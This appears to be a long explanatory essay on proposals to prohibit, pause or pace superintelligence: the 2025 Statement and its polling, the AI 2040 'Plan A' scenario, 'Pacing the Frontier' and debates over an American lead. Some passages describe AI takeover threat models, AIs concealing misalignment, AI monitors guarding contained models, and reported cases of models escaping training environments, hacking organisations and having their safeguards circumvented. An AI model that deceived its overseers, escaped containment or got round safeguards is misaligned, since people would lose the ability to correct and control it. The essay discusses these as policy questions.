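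AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatures at the launch on 22 October, and by that evening the Future of Life Institute had over 15,000. The institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* gives a total of almost 65,000 at about the end of the month, despite its title. A later list from the institute, from after 24 March 2026, has 134,015 names. The first 65,000 signatures took about ten days, and the next 69,000 took at least five months. The institute filters out spam and duplicates but has directly confirmed only some of the names.

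The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, although a few of their employees did. A forum post, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, points out that Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have all said they would like a slower pace. It suggests that they find it convenient to believe coordination is impossible. Amodei later signed a milder employees' statement, which Fortune (2026) covered that July, asking the US government to help build the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary.

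### What the poll found

The institute published a poll along with the Statement. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The firm described "superhuman AI" to respondents as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the preamble's definition.

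Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of respondents thought nobody should ever develop superintelligence, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Together these groups make up the 64% that the institute quotes. Another 16% would let development go ahead, either through normal business or as fast as possible, and Bryson Gillette classed a further 16% as ambiguous.

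These figures give a rough idea of whether the second condition could ever be met. If scientists confirmed that superintelligence was safe, and everyone except the "never" group and the undecided came to support it, support would at best reach 34 + 16 + 16 = 66%. People could disagree about whether two thirds counts as "strong" buy-in.

In Hardin's press release, Tegmark says 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, which overstates the poll's findings. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 5% chose development "as quickly as possible". The other 95% includes about 11% who would leave it to normal business processes, as well as everyone who was ambiguous or unsure.

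The answers about regulation are harder to interpret. The institute reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. But Bryson Gillette found that the three most popular approaches were heavy regulation, regulation like that of pharmaceuticals, and regulation like that of software. Because new drugs need years of trials and most software needs no approval, many respondents probably wanted some rules without having particular ones in mind.

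The description may also have influenced people. They read that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, and that critics warn of "extreme risks", though the description also mentioned "enormous benefits". Ignorance of AI does not seem to explain the caution. Among people who scored highest on a quiz about current AI, 72% were in the cautious group, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. People who rated their own knowledge highly were less cautious, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development.

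The institute polled 1,004 likely voters in February 2026 and got a similar answer. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a broader set of principles that many of the same people endorsed, reports that 69% backed a conditional prohibition of superintelligence. Both polls come from the organisation campaigning for the policy. An earlier YouGov poll, which the institute cites, found that 37% of adults were concerned that AI could end the human race. If that figure is still about right, many people who favour a prohibition must have reasons other than concern about extinction.

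### The two statements of 2023

More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced xAI that July. Fortune (2023) reported that the British computing society BCS called the pause unrealistic and said the letter "played into the hands of bad actors". Silicon Valley ignored the request, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

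In May 2023 another American nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published the *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Amodei all signed, along with Hinton and Bengio. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, quoted it in a speech that September, and governments met at Bletchley Park in November, though it is hard to know how much the statement contributed to that meeting. The statement did not call for a halt to AI development, and the three companies whose leaders had signed it continued to build more powerful models.

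| Statement | What it asks for | When the restriction ends | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months | Did not sign |
| May 2023 | Priority for the risk of extinction | No restriction | Signed |
| October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence | When both conditions hold | Did not sign |

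Mowshowitz declined to sign the March letter but was pleased when it appeared. He now thinks he was wrong to be pleased. Opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, including people who never wanted a pause. He also thinks it weakened the May statement. The 2025 Statement does not cover current models, which should make it harder to attack in the same way, but within days critics called it a demand to stop AI.

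### Why prohibit superintelligence instead of pausing?

A pause ends on a set date, even if no one has learned how to control the next system. Developers can spend six months buying chips and preparing their next training run, then resume where they stopped. Under a prohibition, they cannot build superintelligence until they persuade sceptical scientists, which gives them a reason to fund research that might do so. Tegmark estimated that the leading AI companies spend about 1% of their budgets on safety. He expects them to compete on safety once approval depends on it, as drug companies race to get through clinical trials. A prohibition is also narrower than the pause proposed in 2023, which would have stopped every model above a certain level, including useful ones.

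Its supporters also argue that society cannot learn from this kind of mistake. The usual American approach is to let companies release a product, make them pay for the harm it does, and write standards afterwards. Ball defended that approach for AI but conceded that it works badly for extreme risks, because a company that caused a pandemic would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone. Tegmark objected that a company could not compensate anyone if everyone were dead.

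Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and Nate Soares, its president, go furthest. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill every human. The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers grow AI instead of designing it, and nobody can tell from a model's weights what it has come to want.
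2. What training rewards is not what the AI ends up wanting. Evolution favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food and had many children, and their descendants invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception.
3. A superintelligence with strange aims would have uses for the Earth's resources that leave no room for people. Humans could also get in its way, for instance by building a rival, and they would lose any conflict with it.
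4. Engineers get only one attempt. They can study and correct an AI while it is too weak to overpower them, but the real test comes when it is strong enough, and after a failure nobody would be left to try again.

If they are right, a short pause would achieve almost nothing, because developers would face the same problem with the same methods six months later. Yudkowsky refused to sign the March 2023 letter for this reason, writing in *Time* that it asked for too little and that making superhuman AI safe might take 30 years or more. Soares did sign the 2025 Statement, though he would have worded it differently.

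The argument depends most on its second and fourth steps. The comparison with evolution makes it plausible that an AI's aims will drift away from what its developers rewarded, but it doesn't establish that the drift must be large enough to kill people. The claim that developers get only a single attempt is weaker if AI improves gradually, because they may see many small failures first and learn from them, and the first dangerous system might differ only slightly from the last one they tested. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even a small difference is fatal if it includes the ability to win against humanity. Nobody can test this without taking that risk, which is a reason for caution even if one finds the book overconfident.

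The case for a prohibition depends heavily on the odds of disaster, though it doesn't require certainty. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%. If that meant killing everyone, the expected loss among eight billion people would be 800,000 lives. About 60 million people die every year, so at Ball's odds a year's delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented if superintelligence could have prevented 1.4% of that year's deaths. Tegmark noted that Amodei has spoken of a 15 to 25% risk. At 15%, the expected loss is 1.2 billion lives, about as many as die from all causes in 20 years. This calculation leaves out future generations and assumes that a prohibition works, but it shows why two people who accept the same reasoning can reach opposite conclusions. Tegmark thinks the chance of losing control without regulation is above 90%.

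### The main objections

One objection to a prohibition is that only careful people would obey it. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* argues that outlaws would build superintelligence anyway, and that only a good superintelligence could protect the world from a bad one. But someone would first have to know how to build a good one, which is what the Statement's first condition requires. The objection is also stronger against the 2023 pause, which laboratories could ignore, than against a prohibition. A law would apply to reckless laboratories too, and a training run that needs tens of thousands of advanced chips is hard to hide from the police. It might be much easier to hide from a foreign government, though, and the usual form of the objection in Washington is that China would go ahead.

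Ball first responded that the Statement names no enforcer. According to Mowshowitz, Ball thinks that without worldwide coordination someone will build superintelligence as soon as it is possible, and that a global body able to prevent this would hold dangerous, almost unchecked power. Ball suspects that anyone who wrote the policy out in full would find it much less pleasant to sign. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter.

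Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the drafts of AI 2027, replied that people can decide what they want before working out how to get it. Kokotajlo called the Statement common sense and not a detailed policy proposal. Tegmark compared it to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters did not have to define "child" or "labour" before calling for a ban. In the debate with Ball, he said the vagueness was deliberate, because public agreement creates the political will for experts to draft a law.

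This answers the complaint about vagueness better than the complaint about power. Banning child labour protected a country's own children even if its neighbours did nothing, but banning superintelligence does not protect a country if a neighbour builds it. Such a ban therefore depends almost entirely on the missing enforcer. Researchers have since drafted treaties to fill this gap, which the institute also seems to recognise. When world leaders called for coordination at the United Nations in September 2026, its executive director, Aguirre (2026), welcomed their words in *Statement* but asked for practical solutions.

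Ball also objected that a ban would halt the development of useful AI. A law has to define what it prohibits, and he doubted that anyone could define superintelligence without including systems that people would want. He described an AI that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, outdoes every lawyer and programmer, and speeds up research, including research on AI. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would be inherently dangerous.

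He also saw a problem with the first condition, because scientists cannot find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one. Some official body would therefore need an exemption, which would give it a monopoly on the world's most powerful technology. Once a regulator existed, Ball expected threatened industries and unions to use it against AI that was safe but eliminated jobs. He said he would not worry about the outcome if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he did worry about a panel of interest groups with vaguer concerns.

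Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. It could list outcomes that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require companies to show that their systems will not cause them. He said ordinary tools would continue to be available, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He would be happy to start by requiring only a good quantitative case that a new system will not overthrow the US government.

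This policy is reasonable, but it differs slightly from the one in the Statement. Without a definition, a regulator has to examine every powerful model, which undercuts the promise that only superintelligence is affected. Tegmark also spoke mostly about checks before a company launches a product, while the Statement prohibits development. In AI 2027, the danger comes from Agent-4's work inside OpenBrain, so a test before launch would come too late. Ball noted at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the Statement. Ball was open to some guarantees based on testing, depending on the details.

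### The protests

Far fewer people have joined street campaigns than have signed the call. PauseAI, an international group that started in 2023, wants a treaty to halt the training of more powerful models. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, runs a newer group called Stop the AI Race. Nearly 200 people joined its march in San Francisco in March 2026.

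Its next march, on 11 July, went from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) put the crowd at about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reported more than 200. Hunter's *Photos* (2026) shows a giant PauseAI banner beneath OpenAI's building. The marchers' concerns ranged from human extinction to rents and job losses.

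Later protests in the city drew fewer people. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported that on 17 September dozens marched past Dreamforce, a technology conference with about 43,000 visitors, and asked the city to declare a state of emergency over AI. On 20 October Irreplaceable, a new organisation whose founders include climate activists and labour unions, held rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported about two dozen people at the rally outside OpenAI, some with signs about data centres' water use.

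Most of the marchers had a different demand from the Statement's. Stop the AI Race wants the head of every major laboratory to promise to pause frontier development if all the others credibly do the same. The Hindustan Times describes a temporary halt that would include China, leave existing systems in use, and move researchers to safety work and narrower applications. This would stop far more than superintelligence, though for a shorter time. It is also an easy promise for a chief executive to make, since it requires no action until every rival has made it too. Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked about a collective pause in a January interview, but by July none of the companies had responded to the group directly.

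## The case for slowing down by agreement

A promise to stop if everyone else stops doesn't settle how a company or a country would know that the others had stopped, or what everyone should do with the extra time. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, tried to answer both questions in a new scenario on 9 July 2026. The announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario Plan A and, unlike AI 2027, presents it as what the group thinks should happen.

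According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A argues that people can't stave off superintelligence for good but can slow it down until the world is ready. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Plan A is a scenario that gives America an unusually wise government, but everyone else, including China, has to behave believably, Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner chooses a plan in 2029. Its authors put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo put the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it happens. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 4 to 17% that the world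 adopts the plan and avoids total catastrophe. Kokotajlo recommends it anyway because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### What the two countries would agree

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal that lets each country take its time on safety without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

*Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, describes a scenario in which a deal begins with each country declaring its compute and the whole world stopping the training of new models. Data centres can keep running the models they already have. After a long negotiation, training resumes under joint rules in the early 2030s.

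Both governments also take control of the chip supply by ordering the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers. Existing chips move to licensed data centres that the other country's inspectors can visit. The paper estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips.

The United States and China would each regulate their own companies, with no world regulator. A shared limit on how capable models may be would rise at the same rate for both countries. Other countries would join later, in return for access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

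The most unusual term, Total Research Transparency, would require frontier developers to publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, along with what goes on in their research data centres. Conversations with customers would stay private. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that this would improve safety research, expose dangerous practices, and let the public see which values a company is training into its AI.

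Model weights are the exception, for two reasons that hardlyworking1 quotes from the scenario. A secret project could use published weights to start its own intelligence explosion, and anyone could strip out the safeguards and ask for help with a bioweapon. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore have to publish methods they now keep secret, while in China, DeepSeek would have to stop releasing the weights of its best models.

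The last term, which the authors call "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", deals with what happens if the agreement fails. Compute would keep accumulating during the deal, so a race that restarted later could have ten or even a hundred times as much, and would go faster than the one the deal had interrupted. To prevent this, each country would build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move on the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its own chips before they arrived. The reverse would happen in Mongolia.

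Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a similar idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They expected states to sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, and hoped the threat would deter such bids. Plan A makes that threat part of an agreement, and the targets are buildings in the desert instead of the rival's home territory. Dan Hendrycks complained that the scenario hadn't credited the earlier work, and the AI Futures Project apologised and promised a footnote.

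Some critics mocked the proposed locations for the data centres. In Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Kyle Corbitt doubts that Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centres on the grounds that their country is an easy target. A reader of the scenario pointed out that Mongolia's whole grid supplies about two gigawatts, enough for roughly two large training runs. The authors replied that the builders would put up new power stations along with the data centres.

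### What slows down and what doesn't

Under Plan A, AI keeps improving until the mid-2030s, when the two countries pause at systems that outperform the best human experts. On the scenario's default path, superintelligence would follow such systems within two months. Plan A extends that gap to about five years, which accounts for about half of the ten-year delay.

Everything else moves fast. The economy grows by about 85% in the year to 2033, and governments then have to limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid work. The rest live on a "citizen's dividend", which Alexander says starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for the collapse in prices. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that even if AI were frozen at its present level, it would, over about 20 years, transform the world as much as the internet did.

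Many readers found these numbers absurd, and Mowshowitz also thinks they are too optimistic. But he points out that the recommendation doesn't depend on them. If the economy grew at a tenth of that speed, the argument for pausing before superintelligence would be the same.

During the pause, millions or billions of expert-level AIs work on alignment. They may be misaligned, so the plan relies at first on keeping them in secure data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. The centres' outside connections are so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. Researchers use these AIs to build more trustworthy ones, which then look for designs that people can understand or even prove safe. If that fails, the pause can continue indefinitely.

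If the plan succeeds, humans hand some of their power to aligned AIs in 2040. Alexander's example is an AI that controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for a president attempting a coup. Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan while the authors were writing it, wanted a slower handover. Mowshowitz says the authors did too. Ngo also complained more broadly that an optimistic forecast makes it hard to tell which events the authors want and which they included for realism, and the handover is a good example.

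### Why 2040

AI 2027's good ending depends on researchers solving alignment in a few months. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that he doesn't believe this is possible. The worst failures may stay hidden, because a capable AI that realises it is misaligned can conceal this until it no longer needs to. Researchers would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart a training run with a different design. Safety measures themselves can also take time. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment even in a decade, but a billion honest AIs thinking a hundred times as fast as people might do it in a few years. The plan needs time to build those AIs first.

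The authors' main worry about taking fifty years is that the deal would collapse before anyone had solved alignment, and the race would resume. Alexander's examples are the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which he says barely lasted two years.

Another reason concerns secret projects, and how long China would need to build a superintelligence if it hid a small share of its chips. One reader noticed that the pause begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, yet the secret project seems to need until about 2044. The AI Futures Project answered that the secret project would have the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips, while the world had around 200 million at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research. With one two-hundredth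 of the research compute, the secret project would need 200 years to do a year's work if progress were proportional to compute. The AI Futures Project expects it to take much less, presumably because extra chips bring diminishing returns and the secret project can read everything the open ones publish. Alexander gives the group's estimate as somewhat more than a decade.

Chips and algorithms also improve, so the hardware in a university laboratory can eventually train a model that once needed a data centre the size of a city. Inspectors could not find every machine that small.

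None of this points to 2040 specifically, and the date involves a lot of guesswork. The reasons for going slowly depend on how hard alignment is, and the reasons for hurrying depend on how long governments keep their promises, neither of which anyone knows.

### The plans it rejects

AI 2040 also sketches what happens if the president chooses differently:

- Plan B is to fight China. The United States sabotages Chinese AI projects to give itself more time.
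- Plan C is to burn the lead. The leading American developer slows down for as long as its lead allows, much as OpenBrain does in the better ending of AI 2027.
- Plan D is to race to superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks this is mostly the path the world is still on.
- Plan S is to shut it all down, for decades if possible.

The authors take Plan S seriously and told one reader that it might even be better than Plan A. Plan S is better if the deal would last and more capable AI would add danger without helping much with safety. Plan A is better if the deal is fragile and expert-level AI would speed up alignment research. They think even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, leaving the world racing again without having learned much.

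Nate Soares, whose book argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, prefers Plan S. He thinks people working on alignment with the help of AIs would probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead. But he calls AI 2040 the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, and hopes trying Plan A would produce enough alarming evidence to convince world leaders to stop completely.

### Could better algorithms defeat it?

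Plan A depends on counting chips, inspecting them and keeping them under threat. An algorithm that needed far fewer chips could make these measures useless, and one critic argued that Plan A makes such a discovery more likely by letting researchers publish freely. Most advances in AI spread because someone shared them, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google published in 2017. The critic would treat AI research like nuclear secrets, with security clearances and criminal penalties.

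The AI Futures Project replied that openness should itself discourage this kind of research, because a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its rivals can use at once. The group wants most progress to come from adding compute, since governments can destroy chips if the deal fails but cannot make people forget an algorithm. It also thought secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant warned that if the two governments kept a very efficient algorithm secret between them, each could run it without the other finding out.

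The point about incentives is weaker than it looks. Academics are eager to publish even when they won't own what they discover, and a company that lets its researchers publish may find it easier to hire them. Romeo Dean, a co-author, conceded on a podcast that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators.

A sceptical reader doubted that regulators could slow progress by more than a factor of two. The reader imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset. Its model seems slightly cleverer, though the standard tests don't show it. The American agency has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they were worried about an offshore data centre harming fish. By the time the agency has spoken to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method. A month later there are signs that the new models scheme more, and the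 president has to decide whether this is worth a confrontation.

This seems to me the most convincing objection to the plan.

A chip factory is large enough for satellites to photograph, but a clever training method may be a few pages of text that officials have to understand before they can object to it.

### Would it be better to restrict compute?

Several readers concluded that governments should limit chips and worry less about algorithms. One proposed a variant called Plan A*, which would heavily restrict the supply of compute while algorithms continued to improve, and estimated that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another wanted to dismantle the supply chain by destroying many existing chips, the most advanced factories and the machines that equip them. If the agreement then collapsed, the race could not restart at full speed for 10 to 20 years, which would leave time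 to negotiate a new one.

The AI Futures Project said this might be as good as Plan A or better. But it worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little in a world full of monitored data centres, could overtake everybody in a world without them. The reader answered that spies would probably discover such a project, and that countries willing to blow up their own factories would be willing to bomb it.

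Plan A instead calls for building far more data centres, which makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Tom Davidson, another critic, calls the extra compute "dry tinder". Thomas Larsen, a co-author of Plan A, accepts that building it makes sense only if three conditions listed by hardlyworking1 hold: rapid scaling has large benefits, for instance because secret projects are a real threat; inspectors can reliably check what data centres are doing; and the compute would be destroyed if the deal failed. If any of these is false, the case for restricting chips is stronger.

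### Would the deal hold?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A has elaborate rules for destroying data centres but almost none for settling disputes before they reach that point. In one scene, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the US president calls Xi Jinping and they shout at each other until Xi gives in. A government might hesitate to leave much of its economy vulnerable to a rival without a better way to settle disputes.

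The critique also questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows the other can see it, but the warning that a rival's AI is getting out of control might come from a panel of experts who disagree. A country could also destroy the compute for an unrelated reason, such as a belief that its own economy would suffer less than its rival's.

One author replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The author thought openness and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even without a better design. That may be true once the deal exists, but it gives neither government much reason to sign.

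In the scenario, China signs because it is losing and would gain from an enforced tie. The same critique puts the American lead at about eight months and argues that China's leaders probably wouldn't see this as a threat to their survival. The reply was that whichever country is behind will want a deal more. But the country in front still has to agree, and the scenario assumes that America is wise enough to do so.

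Another objection to Plan A is privacy, since governments could inspect most of what people ask AI to do. The plan reserves the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide for services guaranteed not to keep users' data, and another 100 million for services with a partial guarantee. It allows 100 billion with no guarantee, so at those limits only about 0.1% of the compute has any such protection. Asked about this, the author said Plan A would still work with a much larger protected share, and that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, where fewer companies and countries would control the best AI.

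The deepest disagreement is about whether superintelligence is coming at all. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario too implausible to discuss, and Mowshowitz agrees that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan, because it has real downsides. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, isn't sure which side is right. He suggests that both sides agree now on a set of triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, since developers have already crossed many supposed red lines.

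### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, less than three weeks after AI 2040 appeared, employees of the leading AI companies published a much shorter statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its one request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The reason it gives is that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

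The list grew quickly. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy from the first day, has 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter of them (267) anonymous. Willison gives a total of 1,324 by 2 August. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives also signed, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

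OpenAI also endorsed the statement as a company. Its view is that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The day after publication, Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Congressman Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey announced his support on 4 August, citing recent cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations.

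The statement doesn't call for anyone to slow down now, so a company can endorse it and still start a larger training run. That probably explains why so many people in the industry could sign it.

It could still matter, because the tools take time to build. Alexander thinks the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one to two years of work. Kokotajlo's median date for when AI research will be fully automated is the end of 2028, about 29 months after the statement. If both are right and work had begun at once, the two governments would have had between 5 and 17 months left to negotiate and install everything. If they wait until a slowdown is clearly necessary, they will probably start too late to have the tools ready.

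### Amodei's proposal

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than the employees' statement and proposed a three-part plan to pace frontier development. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, developers in democracies would coordinate with one another, and coordination would then extend worldwide. Altman called for pacing the same month.

The first part is the easiest, since a company can let evaluators in without waiting for its rivals. The evaluators could see how much AI is speeding up research and whether a new model has shown warning signs. But evaluators who find a problem cannot slow the race by themselves, because the company they work in would still fear falling behind.

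Coordination among companies in democracies is meant to reduce that fear. Nearly all the leading companies are American, so a handful of chief executives could arrange most of this coordination, although competition law makes agreements between rivals risky. In a letter the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed pacing framework.

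Such an agreement would not bind Chinese developers, so the third part determines how much time the second can buy.

Amodei and AI 2040 also seem to differ on whether China should be allowed to catch up. Plan A would deliberately let other countries catch up, and would publish the research that would help them. Willison reports that in July Amodei warned about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than America's, and called for a crackdown on companies that copy American models by training on their output. Washington would more readily accept a slowdown that keeps America ahead, but Beijing might never accept one. Some of Plan A's critics think China's leaders would accept equality but never a treaty that made them permanently second.

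### Does pausing alone achieve anything?

Anthropic argues that one company pausing alone would achieve little, because the others would carry on. Axios describes this as the consensus among American developers. The view is also convenient for a company that would rather not pause, which is a reason to examine it.

Suppose the leading company stops for a year and its nearest rival is three months behind but equally fast. The rival catches up after three months and spends the other nine moving ahead. At the end of the year, the world's best AI is three months behind where it would have been, a delay equal to the original lead, and the company that cared enough to stop is nine months behind its rival. With rivals this close, Anthropic is largely right.

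The delay is longer if the rival depends on copying the leader's work, because it has nothing left to copy once it catches up. If it then moves at half its former speed, it makes only four and a half months' worth of progress in the remaining nine, and the delay is seven and a half months. It is unclear whether American companies depend on one another this much. They are close enough together that most could probably keep going without copying the leader.

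The argument also relies on the danger arriving on the same date whoever builds the system. But if a developer has good reason to think its newest system is deceiving it, as in AI 2027, shutting that system down removes an immediate danger, even if a rival builds something similar three months later. A company that pauses development of new models also need not lose all its customers, because it can keep selling the models it has.

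Every leading company can argue that stopping alone would change little. Each may be right, but all of them stopping together could change a great deal. So the argument supports promising to stop if the others do, and making some effort to let others verify that promise, but not going as fast as possible in the meantime.

If every American developer stopped and China's did not, Chinese companies would need about eight months to catch up at their present pace. They would then have to continue with far less compute and no newer American models to learn from. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States would also slow China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. If China refused, the United States would already have lost much of its lead.

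## The case for keeping the American lead

Most officials in Washington reject Kokotajlo's idea of regulating American companies first because America might lose its lead. Some supporters of keeping the lead treat winning as the goal. Others, including Anthropic, want a large lead mainly because it would give American developers time to be careful. Both groups fear a Chinese victory, but they disagree about regulation and about what America should do once it is well ahead.

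### Winning as the goal

In September 2026 President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the line as a sign of how firmly the idea of a race has taken hold in the United States. A Treasury speaker quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) answered calls for a pause by saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

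In 2024, before Trump's second term, Congress's advisory commission on China recommended that the United States acquire AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" in May 2025 and later introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules.

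The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assumes, according to the Wilson Center, that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits for decades. In this sense, winning means that a bank in Jakarta or a hospital in Nairobi runs American models on American chips. Much of the plan is industrial policy, such as new power lines, apprenticeships and loans for exporters.

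There is a serious case for going fast. People could die because of a delay, and safety research may depend on progress, because researchers want to study the strongest models and use them as assistants. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out both points before arguing that racing is a mistake.

People who want to keep the American lead tend to see regulation as a handicap. In December 2025 Trump signed an order to identify state AI laws that the administration might challenge, and in January the Justice Department set up a task force to fight them in court. But the administration has taken some steps on safety. The Commerce Department's testing centre has published evaluations of several Chinese models. In June 2026 the government temporarily limited foreigners' access to Anthropic's strongest model after the company's partners found ways round the model's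 safeguards.

The two groups disagree sharply about selling chips to China. If winning means that the world runs on American technology, these sales can look like part of winning. Dario Amodei compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then bragging that Boeing made the missile casings. The Wilson Center found no major revision of the Biden-era chip controls by August 2026, but Rendall and colleagues count the sales of Nvidia's H200 as a loosening, and as evidence that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. Their description seems more accurate, given how many chips the government has since approved for China.

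It is also unclear when anyone would have won. Anthropic's essay on competition with China, *2028* (2026), objects that the word "race" suggests a finish line, and instead describes an ongoing contest for advantage. That seems right, but it is a problem for anyone whose goal is to win, because America would never reach a point where it had won and could safely slow down.

The plan's economic case does not require a race to superintelligence either. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without one. A senator could support every power line and export loan in the plan and still vote to prohibit superintelligence.

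### A lead that buys time

The other version of the argument starts from the danger of the technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let America "cash in" parts of it, for example by doing extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion. Amodei makes a similar case in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He would deny chips to autocracies, which would give democracies a buffer they could use to build powerful AI more carefully.

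Anthropic's essay appeared in May, and a second one by Amodei followed in June. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI that outdoes the best human experts could exist by about 2028, and it will be the main source of military and economic power.
2. The Chinese Communist Party would use such AI to entrench its rule at home and to coerce other countries.
3. If democracies stopped, China would carry on, and nobody could make it stop.
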